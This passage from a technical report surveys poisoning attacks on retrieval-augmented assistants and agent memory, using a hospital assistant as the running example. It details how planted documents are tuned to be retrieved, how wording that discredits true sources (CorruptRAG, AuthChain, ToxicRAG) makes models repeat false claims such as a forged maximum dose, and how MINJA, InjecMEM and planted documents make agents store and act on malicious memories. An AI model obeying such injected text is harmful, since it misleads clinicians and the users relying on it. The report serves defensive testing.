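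In the hospital, a question about a common blood thinner might resemble question B, because many guidelines and letters discuss the drug. A question about a rarely used drug might have only one closely matching source, so almost any text on the subject could fill the other four places in the top five. A tester can find such questions without planting any text by running a sample of real queries and recording the k-th passage's score for each. These scores are comparable only within one embedding model. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that some models, such as E5, give high similarities even to unrelated texts, so 0.82 is not a safety threshold for other systems.

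Qian's results complicate the finding about size. Qian enlarged a single collection from 100,000 to 21 million passages, and recall@10 fell from 86.4% to 74.2%. The formula predicts this drop, because adding clean passages can raise the k-th best score but never lower it. Chang and colleagues compared different collections, which varied in subject and style as well as size, and this probably hid the effect. But making the collection 210 times as large lowered the attacker's recall by only about 12 percentage points, so a hospital gains little protection from having a large store. Adding a few good documents on a thinly covered drug would probably help more than adding a million on other subjects.

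### Transfer between embedding models

Both the gradient method and the black-box search tune the text to a particular embedding model, so it may not be retrieved if the application uses a different one. For tests on FiQA, Chang and colleagues built retrieval parts with a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. These worked well on other Qwen models but reached the top five in only 10% of cases when the application used OpenAI's model. Retrieval parts built with OpenAI's model transferred much better, reaching the top five in an average of 74% of cases across the eight models and failing badly only on Contriever.

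OpenAI's model was also the most sensitive to where the retrieval part was placed. Moving it from the start of the text to the twentieth position cut recall from 80% to nearly zero, and scattering its tokens through the text cut recall to 6%. Most of the other models stayed above 80% after scattering. Some applications put a title or file name in front of each chunk before embedding it, which could also lower recall. An attacker who knew this could compensate, though, because optimizing the tokens for the end of the text still gave 60% recall.

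Qian's planted texts, which were optimized against Contriever, transferred more evenly to five other retrievers, including commercial models from OpenAI and Cohere. Recall@10 on those five ranged from 57.2% to 72.8%, compared with 84.6% on Contriever. One likely reason is that each text began as a genuine passage about the question, so much of its similarity to the question came from its subject rather than a quirk of one model. Keeping the name of the embedding model secret therefore makes a string of optimized tokens less reliable but does less to stop a planted text that is about the question.

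### Hybrid search, rerankers and chunking

Chang and colleagues tested only embedding search, and they list hybrid search and reranking among the gaps in their work. Hybrid search combines embedding similarity with a keyword score, usually BM25, which rewards a passage for containing the query's words, especially rare ones. Later papers have tested other attacks on such systems, with mixed results.

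*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that a simple mix of BM25 and embedding search blocked every gradient-guided attack in its experiments, each of which used two planted documents. BM25 scores a document only on tokens that appear in the query, so other tokens don't raise its score even if they bring its embedding closer to the query's. But an attacker can raise the BM25 score by copying the query into the planted text. In tests by Sung and colleagues, five texts containing the full query and a payload reached the top ten of a hybrid retriever for 100% of queries in SciFact and 91% in NFCorpus. That retriever used an older statistical method instead of a modern embedding model, but its keyword half was standard BM25. A tester who tries only gradient-optimized text on a hybrid system could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

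Qian's texts, which read as ordinary prose, were also retrieved. The table gives recall@10 on a collection of 361,000 passages. For the last column, Qian gave the attack access to a reranker similar to the defender's. For the hybrid system, Qian also rewarded the attack for using words from the query.

| Retrieval system | Standard attack | Attack adapted to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search only | 84.6% | Not applicable |
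| Hybrid search | 79.2% | Not tested |
| Embedding search and reranker | 73.2% | 79.4% |
| Hybrid search and reranker | 67.3% | 71.6% |

Larger rerankers did somewhat better, reducing the standard attack's success rate to about 68% without hybrid search, but Qian did not test the adapted attack on them. A reranker scores the text of a passage, so a vector close to the query's vector is not enough to make the passage rank highly. But a false passage can still rank highly if it is relevant and well written.

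*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that chunking can also weaken a planted text. Many attack papers calculate similarity for the whole planted document, but applications often score it in pieces. Nie and colleagues divided the similarity of the best piece by that of the whole document. At the smallest chunk size they report, 128, the median ratio for texts made with the PoisonedRAG method was 0.319. At that ratio, a document that scored 0.80 as a whole would have a best piece scoring about 0.26. In their tests, rerankers reliably promoted a piece only when the ratio was at least 0.70, and none of the 100 PoisonedRAG documents reached that level.

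An attacker can get around this by making every piece work by itself. When Nie and colleagues wrote documents in which each passage had its own retrieval part and payload, the median ratio at the same chunk size rose to 0.807. The EchoLeak researchers had done much the same by hand, repeating their instructions under a series of headings. A short text may avoid the problem entirely because it can fit into one chunk.

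These papers fill only part of the gap, because the attacks by Qian and by Nie and colleagues rely mainly on white-box access to a retriever or a similar model. They don't show how well the ten-token strings from a black-box search would work against a hybrid system with a reranker. The practical way to find out is to run the test through the application's whole pipeline, with its real chunk size and with keyword search and the reranker switched on.

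### Targeting a topic instead of a question

So far, the attacker has had a particular question in mind. More often, an attacker would know only the subject, such as a certain drug, and would want the planted text to be retrieved however people phrase their questions about it.

The usual approach is to collect or invent sample questions, average their embeddings and write the planted text so that its embedding is close to the average. This works better when the questions are alike. Suppose two questions have the embeddings (4, 3) and (3, 4). A text with the embedding (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to each. If the questions are instead (5, 0) and (0, 5), the same text has a similarity of only 0.71 to each, which will often be too low for the text to be retrieved. An attacker who wants to cover unrelated questions therefore divides them into groups and plants a text for each group.

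Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GASLITE on eight topics in MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages. For each topic, they used half of the questions to prepare ten planted passages and the other half to test them. On six of the nine retrieval models, at least one planted passage reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen questions on average. On every model, at least one reached the top 100 almost every time. Reaching the top 100 matters because some systems fetch about 100 candidates and leave the final choice to a reranker.

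When the targets were unseen questions on any subject, planting 100 passages got at least one into the top ten for only 5% to 20% of the questions on most models. The topic tests also showed differences between models that the single-question tests had not. With Contriever, one passage per topic reached the top ten every time. Models whose embeddings point in a narrow range of directions tended to be easier targets than those whose embeddings are more spread out, although the researchers present this only as a correlation.

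They also tested two cases closer to real use. In one, they invented a phone brand and added ten passages promoting it to the 8.8 million, along with 200 promoting its competitors. Plain advertising copy never reached the top ten, but when they added optimized retrieval parts, the brand appeared there for 76.2% of unseen questions about buying a phone. In the other, they loaded the Harry Potter books into Open WebUI and added ten passages prepared earlier from MS MARCO questions about the character. The application chunked everything as usual and passed the top three passages to the model. These included a planted passage for 65% of 20 new questions, compared with 5% when the planted passages had no retrieval part. The sample is small, but they had prepared the passages without using the books or the test questions.

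*UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) targeted a wider range of subjects. The researchers sorted 500 varied questions into 100 groups of similar size, putting questions with similar meanings together, and used the gradient method to write one text for each group. At least one planted text ranked in the top five for 84.4% to 99.6% of the questions, depending on the collection. The figure was 87.6% for the largest collection, which had 47.8 million Wikipedia passages.

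This is far higher than GASLITE's 5% to 20%, but the attacker had an easier task. In UniC-RAG's main tests, the attacker prepared the texts using the same 500 questions that were later tested, although Xu and colleagues' survey groups it with attacks on unknown future questions. The default retriever was also Contriever. When Geng and colleagues had a language model reword the questions before searching, recall@5 hardly changed on three of the collections but fell from 84.4% to 68.8% on MS MARCO. Grouping the questions mainly reduces the number of texts needed, which matters to an attacker who has to send each one as a separate email or letter. Repeating each question in its own planted text did about as well or slightly better, but took 500 texts instead of 100.

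Chen, He and colleagues (2025) give the attacker the fewest advantages in *MIRAGE*. They reviewed 12 earlier attack methods and found that each required something an outsider might not have, such as the retriever's internals, the users' questions or the contents of the store. Their attacker has none of these and can plant only one document. The attacker starts with a genuine document, such as a medical guideline, and changes one or more facts. A language model then plays six kinds of reader, from novice to expert, and writes questions each might ask. The attacker works a few of these questions into the prose and revises the document repeatedly, using another retriever and language model as stand-ins for the ones under attack.

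Chen and colleagues limit the number of questions they work into the document, because too many would blur its embedding and weaken its match with any one of them. They tested the method with three retrievers on long documents about medicine, finance and world events, using real questions that had not been used to write the planted text. They report that it outperformed earlier attacks.

At the hospital, someone who has never used the assistant could therefore take a public dosing guideline, change the maximum dose and submit it through any route the inventory shows to be open. The forged guideline would have nearly the same embedding as the genuine one, so the retriever would probably return both. The model would then receive two different maximum doses and could give either in its answer.

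## Testing whether the model repeats a false claim it retrieves

Once the forged guideline and the genuine one are both in the prompt, the attack succeeds only if the model gives the forged maximum dose. A model adopts a false claim when it repeats the planted claim despite the true passages beside it and anything it learned about the subject in training. Training may help the model resist a false claim about the usual dose of a common blood thinner, which appears in many textbooks, but it can't help with the dose a particular patient was taking at discharge, because that patient's records weren't in the training data.

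A tester can check whether the model repeats a false claim, separately from whether the retriever finds it, by putting the planted text directly into the prompt alongside the passages the retriever returns for the same question. Most published success rates combine the two, and they depend heavily on how many of the passages in the prompt were planted.

### PoisonedRAG

The PoisonedRAG experiments by Zou and colleagues are the usual point of comparison for later attacks. The attacker chooses M target questions and a false answer for each. If D is the original store and G is the set of planted texts, the attacker wants the G that maximizes

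(1/M) × Σ I[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ ]

Here Qᵢ is a target question, Rᵢ is its false answer, and E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G) is the set of top-k passages that the retriever returns after the attacker plants the texts. I is 1 if the model gives the false answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the whole expression is the attack success rate (ASR). The attacker can't calculate the ASR because they have no access to the stored texts or the application's model, so they prepare each text separately and test it on another model.

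To make a payload, Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a passage of about 30 words that would lead a reader to the false answer. They then tested a model with only this passage. If it didn't give the false answer, they requested a new passage, up to 50 requests. On average, one to three requests were enough. In the black-box version, the retrieval part was a copy of the question.

The experiments covered three collections: Natural Questions, with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages; HotpotQA, with 5.2 million Wikipedia passages and questions that often combine facts from several articles; and MS MARCO, the web collection from the retrieval tests. Each collection was tested with 100 questions that had short factual answers, and five texts were planted per question. With Google's PaLM 2, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the questions for Natural Questions, 99% for HotpotQA and 91% for MS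 MARCO. Before the texts were planted, the same system answered between 70% and 83% of the questions correctly. Across eight models, the success rate ranged from 88% to 99%, but all eight, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, date from 2023 or earlier.

These rates also come from a set-up that favored the attacker. The application passed five passages to the model, and the attacker had planted five, so the model often saw only planted text. Zou and colleagues therefore also varied how many of the five passages were planted.

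| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted text succeeded about half the time, even with four other passages in the prompt. But those passages may not have contradicted it, because a passage can rank in the top five without containing the answer.

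Raising k, the number of passages retrieved, has a similar effect to planting fewer texts. With five planted texts, every passage retrieved beyond the fifth is clean, and the success rate falls. At k = 50, when planted texts made up about a tenth of the context, the attack still worked on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. Planting more than k texts gains the attacker little, since only k of them can reach the model.

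Ordinary quality checks would probably miss an attack like this. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions they had not targeted, the retriever returned the black-box attack texts for 0.3% of them, and those texts changed none of the answers.

The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the output, which slightly overstates the harm. Some payloads set the false claim in an "alternate universe", and GPT-4 sometimes repeated this but then gave the true answer. When the researchers judged the answers by hand, the attack success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

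### Attacks that need only one document

An attacker can't always plant five texts per question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that PoisonedRAG works so well because its texts outnumber the true ones. For most of the 50 Natural Questions queries they checked, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer. When they limited PoisonedRAG's black-box version to one text per question, it succeeded 52% to 83% of the time, depending on the collection and which of four OpenAI models they used.

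Their own attack, CorruptRAG, makes a single document more effective by discrediting the others. The document mentions the correct answer but describes it as an outdated error found in many sources, then presents the false answer as the latest finding. A genuine passage then seems to confirm this account because it looks like one of the outdated sources. One version of the attack uses a fixed template, and the other uses a language model to rewrite the template as ordinary prose. On the same models and collections, the two versions succeeded between 84% and 98% of the time.

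Adding more true passages did not help much against CorruptRAG. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, extra passages containing the correct answer cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80% for the template and from 95% to 81% for the prose version. CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer, which Zhang and colleagues consider easy because the attacker can ask the application the question first. At the hospital, a patient with portal access could get the correct answer this way for a guideline but not for another patient's record.

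*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called AuthChain. It gives three reasons why a single planted document tends to fail. Models favor answers that several documents share, they favor answers that fit what they already know, and a text that merely starts with the user's question looks unnatural. AuthChain compensates by making the planted document more complete than the competing documents. A language model first identifies what the user is asking for, which people or things the question mentions and how they are related. It then writes a passage that covers all of these, and a second model call checks for omissions. The last step adds a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution.

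This matters most for complicated questions. If a doctor asks about the dose for a patient with kidney disease who also takes another drug, each genuine guideline may cover only one part of the question, while the planted passage covers all of it. In *One Shot Dominance*, the false answer planted by AuthChain appeared in an average of 87.0% of outputs on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions, across six models ranging from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3. These rates, too, include outputs that also contain the true answer.

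*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes the most recent of these attacks, which combines elements of the other two. The attacker drafts a document claiming that accepted knowledge has changed. It gives the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and names several institutions that supposedly agree on the new one. If a test model doesn't give the false answer after reading the draft, the attacker revises the draft up to twice.

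Lu and colleagues compared the attacks on four small models (4 billion to 8 billion parameters), using one document per question. The table gives the range of success rates across those models.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, prose | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
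| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

ToxicRAG's lead over AuthChain and the prose version of CorruptRAG is uncertain because Lu and colleagues ran each test once and may have used different samples of questions for different attacks. Their separate test of retrievers repeated one combination with what appear to be the same settings, and ToxicRAG's success rate with Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions was 71% instead of 88%. That 17-point difference is more than three times ToxicRAG's lead over AuthChain for that model. The stores were also tiny, with 200 clean passages for HotpotQA and at most 127 for Natural Questions, while the full collections have millions.

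PoisonedRAG's weakness with a single document is better supported, because Zhang and colleagues also found it with other models and full-size collections. The two studies' results differ for CorruptRAG's template, which did about as well as the prose version on OpenAI's models but much worse on the small ones. A tester should therefore try several wordings on the hospital's own model before concluding that it resists planted claims.

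### The same poisoned store in four designs

All of these tests used a pipeline with one search and one answer, apart from a few by Zou and colleagues, who found lower success rates against a multi-step agent. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested whether the application's design makes a difference when the store, the planted texts and the model stay the same. The model was GPT-5-mini, and the store was the full Natural Questions collection. Korn used 921 questions for which the retriever's top ten included a document with the correct answer, and planted one text for each question.

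The first of the four designs was basic RAG, which puts ten passages into one prompt. The second was agentic RAG, which gives the model tools to search repeatedly and open individual documents. The third was MADAM-RAG, which gives each of the ten passages to a separate model instance, has the instances debate, and uses another instance to write the final answer. The fourth was a recursive language model, which writes code to search and compare text and calls itself on parts of it. It received every passage from any article that appeared in the top 100 results, typically about 2,600 passages.

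Korn tried two planted texts with the same false answer. One was a plain passage in the style of the collection, and the other was CorruptRAG's prose version. An attack succeeded if the system gave the false answer and not the correct one. Both attack columns below cover only questions that the design answered correctly before planting and for which the planted text reached the model.

| Design | Correct answers before planting | Success of plain false passage | Success of CorruptRAG | Median response time |
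|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% | 6.4 s |
| Agentic RAG | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% | 11.0 s |
| MADAM-RAG | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% | Not compared here |
| Recursive language model | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | 79.5 s |

CorruptRAG's success rate differed by almost 58 percentage points between basic RAG and the recursive model, although both answered about 92% of the questions correctly with an unpoisoned knowledge base. Agentic RAG roughly halved the attack's success rate and added less than five seconds to the response time.

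In basic RAG, the plain passage succeeded on 32.8% of all questions and CorruptRAG on 83.0%. Part of this difference comes from retrieval, because the retriever returned the plain passage for only about 61.5% of the questions but returned CorruptRAG's text, which begins with the question, for nearly all of them. To isolate the effect of the wording, Korn looked only at questions for which both texts had reached the model. CorruptRAG still succeeded more often, by 32.2 percentage points in basic RAG, 30.2 in agentic RAG and 8.2 in the recursive model. In MADAM-RAG the wording made no measurable difference.

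Korn attributes most of this advantage to CorruptRAG's claim that other sources are out of date. That is plausible, but the copied question may contribute as well. Zou and colleagues suspected that a question at the start of a planted text also helps persuade the model, and Korn's comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

Agentic RAG may do better because its additional searches find more passages that support the true answer. But 63% of its wrong answers repeated CorruptRAG's language about outdated or incorrect sources, compared with 34% for basic RAG. A doctor reading such an answer would see both the false dose and a reason to distrust the correct one.

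The recursive model's advantage is harder to explain. It may compare sources more carefully, or the planted text may have less influence among 2,600 passages than among ten. Korn notes that the plain passage reached the recursive model more often than it reached the other designs, yet still rarely succeeded. Korn takes this as a sign that dilution by other passages is not the whole explanation, but a passage that reaches the model can still be heavily outnumbered. Testing this would require giving the same passages to a design that reads them all at once, and about 90% of these collections were too long for GPT-5-mini to read that way.

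MADAM-RAG's figures are the least reliable. Even on the clean store, Korn's version didn't commit to an answer 41.4% of the time, and it differed from the original in ways that may have hurt its performance. With CorruptRAG's text in the store, it listed competing answers without choosing one in 52.2% of cases. This might be acceptable for a question about a maximum dose, if staff then check the guideline, but not for an assistant that has to answer routine questions.

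No design often gave the correct answer while also warning about the conflicting source. Korn's automatic judge classified 7.5% of basic RAG's answers to the CorruptRAG questions and 21.6% of MADAM-RAG's as doing both, but a comparison with human labels showed that about half of such classifications were wrong.

The study used one model, GPT-5-mini, and one set of questions, many of which the model could probably answer from training. Korn also didn't adapt the planted texts to each design, so an attacker who knew the design might succeed more often. Even so, the results show that a success rate measured on basic RAG can greatly overstate or understate the rate for an application that processes its sources differently.

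### What makes a model side with a passage

Models give a lot of weight to whether a passage answers the question. Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on two systems designed to be more careful with retrieved text. In Self-RAG, the model decides when to use retrieved text and reviews its own answers, and in CRAG, a separate evaluator checks the passages for relevance. The black-box attack still succeeded on 73% to 87% of the questions, so checking for relevance does little against text written specifically to answer the question.

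The evidence that apparent authority helps an attack is weaker. AuthChain and ToxicRAG both cite institutions, but they also use other techniques that could explain their success. Lu and colleagues varied the number of institutions requested, from five to 25, and the success rate changed little. They caution that this doesn't show whether such names make a model trust a text. Particular words don't seem essential. Zhang and colleagues removed "outdated", "incorrect", "latest" and "correct" from CorruptRAG's template one at a time, and the attack remained effective each time, so a filter that looks for any one of these words would be easy to avoid.

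Studies of how models respond when retrieved text contradicts their training have produced very different results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two of them. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped one name for another in a passage, and the models kept to the answer from their training 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages that argued for a different answer, and the models followed the passage 96% of the time. The 2026 paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. A tester who only changes the number in a genuine guideline may therefore get a lower success rate than an attacker who writes a coherent passage around the false number.

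More recent models are also vulnerable. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues (2025), also described in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible text that contradicted that knowledge. However, Korn cites a 2025 benchmark in which systems built on Anthropic's Claude were markedly more resistant to poisoning than others. The newest model attacked in any of the five poisoning studies, GPT-5-mini, came out in 2025, so those studies' success rates can't replace a test of a model released since.

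The length and structure of the correct answer may also affect whether the attack works. Questions that were vulnerable in all four of Korn's designs tended to have short answers (median 15 characters), while those that resisted the attack had longer answers with several parts (median 56). Many of the hospital's riskiest questions, such as those about a maximum dose, have very short answers. A test set should include plenty of these, along with questions about individual patients, because the model has no knowledge of its own about those patients that could contradict a false claim.

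## Testing what users' queries leave in an agent's memory

The false claims discussed so far have to be planted in a document store. An attacker who can only send queries can't do that, but can try to make an agent write a malicious record in its own memory bank.

Two rates measure how well such an attack works. The injection success rate (ISR) is the share of attempts in which the agent writes the malicious record as the attacker intended. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of victims' later queries on which the attack succeeds. It can be much lower than the ISR because the agent still has to retrieve the stored record and follow it.

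### How MINJA works

Dong and colleagues call their attack MINJA, short for memory injection. It needs a memory bank that all users share. The attacker picks a victim term, such as the name of a drug, and a target term of the same type. The attacker wants the agent to work out the answer for the target term when anyone later asks about the victim term.

An honest record is a pair (q, R(q)), where q is a question and R(q) is the reasoning that answers it. The attacker wants the agent to store

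(q_A, [b, R(q_B)])

Here q_A is an ordinary question about A, and q_B is the same question about B. The bridging step, b, is a short statement that connects them, such as "A's data is now saved under B's name." The agent would not normally write this, because nothing in a question about A leads to B. The attacker therefore adds a note to the question that gives a plausible administrative reason for switching from A to B.

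Suppose someone with a login to the hospital's patient portal wants doctors to see the wrong maximum dose for drug A. The table shows a simplified version of the attack.

| Round | What the attacker submits | What the assistant stores as its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A question about A's maximum dose, with a note that A's entry now stands under B and that the assistant should use B's | A's entry is under B, so look up B and report that dose |
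| 2 | The same question, with a shorter note saying only that the entry has moved | The same |
| 3 | The question alone | The same |

In round 3, the question no longer mentions B, but the assistant still makes the switch because the retriever returns records of nearly identical questions from the earlier rounds, and the model follows their pattern. Dong and colleagues shortened the note in four or five steps, depending on the dataset. They repeated the process with different questions about the same term because the attacker can't know how a victim will phrase a question.

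Later, a doctor asks for the maximum dose of drug A for an elderly patient. The retriever returns the record from round 3, which has no unusual text to lower its similarity to the doctor's question. The assistant copies the record's reasoning and gives B's maximum dose as A's. Someone reviewing only the stored questions would see nothing odd, although the switch is visible in the stored reasoning.

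The attacker's permissions limit which switches are possible. In this hospital, a portal user can ask about guidelines but can't open other patients' records, so switching one patient for another would probably require a staff login. User feedback is a weak safeguard because the attacker is the one who rates the malicious answer.

### Results on three agents

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on three agents. EHRAgent, built by Shi and colleagues, worked with MIMIC-III and eICU, two databases of real hospital records. RAP shopped in a simulated store. The third agent, which Dong and colleagues built themselves, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge.

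The researchers tried nine pairs of victim and target terms in each of six configurations. For each pair on the hospital and shopping data, they mixed 15 attack questions with 50 ordinary ones in random order, then asked 30 new questions containing the victim term. On MMLU, they used 10 attack questions, 30 ordinary ones and 10 test questions.

| Agent and dataset | Model | What the attack changes | ISR | ASR |
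|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | The patient | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | GPT-4 | The drug | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, Webshop | GPT-4 | The product | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, Webshop | GPT-4o | The product | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4 | The answer's letter | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4o | The answer's letter | 100% | 68.9% |

The average ISR was 98.2% and the average ASR was 76.8%. The agents nearly always wrote the record to memory, so most of the variation in the attack's success came from whether they used it later. Performance on questions without the victim term fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points or less on the hospital and shopping data, so ordinary quality tests would probably miss the attack. On MMLU it fell by 10 points, which is one of the ten questions tested for each pair.

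For these rates, Dong and colleagues counted a success whenever the response contained the attacker's reasoning, whether or not the final answer could have hurt anyone. On MMLU, the attack moved the answer four letters along the alphabet, turning B into F on a question with options A to D, which most users would notice. The drug and patient switches are more realistic.

The attacker also supplied much of the agent's memory. On MIMIC-III, each of the 15 attack questions went through five versions, leaving up to 75 malicious records. Ordinary users added 50 records, none about the victim term, and the agent started with four. A hospital assistant that had run for a year would have a very different mix of records.

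Gradual shortening helped more with getting the record written than with the final result. On three of the eICU pairs, leaving it out cut the ISR from 93.3% to 75.6%, but the ASR only from 87.8% to 82.2%. A tester could therefore get a useful early result without reproducing every step.

### Legitimate records already in memory

To test the effect of a fuller memory, Dong and colleagues varied the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100 while keeping the number of attack questions the same. The ASR fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU and from 98.9% to 97.8% on Webshop with GPT-4o. Each figure covers three pairs of terms.

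They suggest that MIMIC-III differs because its questions are short and follow the same few patterns for every patient. Questions that differ only in the patient's number will have close embeddings, so a benign record about another patient can displace the malicious one from the top k. The hospital's routine questions may well be like this.

None of those ordinary questions mentioned the victim term, so the test left out the records most likely to compete with the attacker's. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested the attack on a memory that already held correct records about the victim. They put six legitimate records into a hospital agent's memory, two of them about the patient under attack, and tried 50 wordings of the attacker's note. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini or on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

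| Legitimate records at the start | Attack queries | Records retrieved (k) | Malicious record in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini | ASR, GPT-4o-mini | ASR, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 100% | 62% | 52.94% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 26.67% | 6.67% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 26% | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 50% | 20% | 13.33% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 100% | 38% | 27.27% |

Sunil and colleagues label the fourth column ISR, but they explain its changes by whether the retriever brought the malicious record into the victim's prompt, so the column is not comparable with the ISR that Dong and colleagues report. The label may also mean something different for Llama, whose rate stayed near 99% even when no attack succeeded.

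For GPT-4o-mini, the legitimate records seem to have helped in two ways. They kept the malicious record out of the top three in about three-quarters of cases, and they made it less effective when it was retrieved. With k = 10, the malicious record always reached the prompt, but the attack succeeded in 38% of cases instead of 62%. Six legitimate records and four attack queries make ten, so the agent was probably retrieving its whole memory at that setting.

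The drop from 62% to 6.67% is large, but the test covered only one pair of patients and one question, about the length of a patient's last stay in intensive care. The attack was also weaker than the original. The attacker sent two or four queries, all with some version of the note, before the test question, which was the first without one. In the original attack, up to 15 questions about the victim had gone into memory without a note before the test.

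This difference matters because the agent compared questions by edit distance, which counts single-character changes. Suppose a benign stored question differs from the victim's by 30 characters, while the attacker's is identical except for an added 100-character note. The benign record ranks higher because it is closer. An attacker who got the agent to store the question without the note would reduce the distance to zero.

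Edit distance is a realistic choice because EHRAgent was designed to use it, but many memory systems compare embeddings. Dong and colleagues found that MINJA worked about equally well with six embedding models. There is also some doubt about which data Sunil and colleagues used, because they name MIMIC-III as their source but their patient numbers have the format that Dong and colleagues show for eICU.

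The experiment is therefore good evidence that correct records about the victim weaken the attack, but it is a poor guide to how well a more persistent attacker would do. Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to attack this way. That is probably true for a common drug that doctors ask about every day, but a newly approved drug or a patient admitted this morning may have no earlier records, however large the memory is.

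A realistic test would start from a copy of the application's actual memory and use some victim terms with many existing records, some with a few and some with none. The results should include a separate attack success rate for each group, along with the number of queries the attacker sent.

### A single interaction

*InjecMEM* describes an attack that needs only one query, while MINJA takes dozens, which a rate limit or a watchful operator might catch. The attacker chooses a topic, such as health, and tries to make the agent give a fixed response whenever someone asks about it. The planted message has two parts: the anchor, which helps the agent retrieve it, and the command, which is the payload.

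The anchor names the topic and lists common subjects within it. For health, it lists dozens of symptoms and treatments. As in the topic attacks on document stores, this brings the record's embedding close to the average of many possible questions. The anchor also supplies keywords, which help because MemoryOS, the main system tested, matches records by keywords as well as embeddings.

The command is a short string that the attacker finds by gradient-guided search, this time to change what the model writes instead of where the text ranks. The attacker can't know what other memories will surround the record or where in the prompt it will appear, so the search minimizes an average over many simulated prompts:

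L(c) = average over i and p of [ −log P( y | Cᵢ,ₚ(c) ) ]

In this formula, c is the command, y is the response the attacker wants, and Cᵢ,ₚ(c) is simulated prompt i with the command inserted at position p. P is the probability that the model responds with y. A low L means the model is likely to give that response wherever the command is inserted. The attacker needs white-box access to the model to calculate the gradients, but does not need to know how the memory system works internally.

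The researchers filled MemoryOS with synthetic conversations on 19 topics, planted one malicious record and then asked questions on the target topic. The retriever returned it for 61.4% of the first questions after planting, but for only 35.4% across the first 50. *InjecMEM* attributes the decline to the growing number of stored conversations on the same topic, which fits the finding that relevant records compete with malicious ones. When the anchor was a plain paragraph about the topic, the rate across the first 50 questions was 8.8%.

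The attack's headline ASR of 76.6% covers only the cases in which the retriever returned the record. Across all questions, the ASR was 35.6%. That figure uses a retrieval rate of 46.5%, the average of the rates for the first question, the first ten and the first 50. For the first 50 questions alone, the retrieval rate was 35.4%, so the ASR would be about 0.354 × 0.766, or 27%. On MemGPT, another memory system, the overall ASR was 18.1%.

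*InjecMEM* mainly tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The same command still worked on a fine-tuned copy in 75.6% of cases when the retriever returned it, but never on the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions. Preparing the command on two sizes at once raised the rates on those versions from zero to 36.8% and 64.2%, respectively. Commands didn't carry over to a model family that the attacker hadn't prepared for. A hospital that runs a fine-tuned open model is therefore more exposed than one that uses a closed commercial model, though *InjecMEM* did not test closed models. The attacker wanted the model to respond with an abusive refusal to answer, which would disrupt a ward but not mislead a doctor about a dose.

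*InjecMEM* doesn't specify whose memory the attacker writes to. In its main scenario, "benign users" ask questions after the attacker has planted a record. This works only if the attacker and the users share a memory store or the attacker has got into a victim's account. Yet MemoryOS keeps a profile of its user, which suggests a personal assistant. In the paper's other route, a compromised tool returns an email containing the planted text, and the victim's own agent records it. This route needs no shared memory, but the attacker must control something the agent reads.

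### Documents that cause a false memory

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied that route with ordinary documents. Their attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or shared file. When a user asks an assistant to process it, the assistant saves a false memory about that user, such as a preference for a brand or a standing wish to upload exported files to a particular address. The memory may have no effect until a later conversation on a related subject. The attacker never accesses the memory directly or takes part in that conversation.

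The researchers tested 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or character. In the other 200, it was about how an agent should use tools or carry out tasks. The table gives results for assistants that save memories with their own tool. The last column shows how often an agent acted on a false memory that was in its prompt during a related task.

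| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false rule for agents | Acted on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
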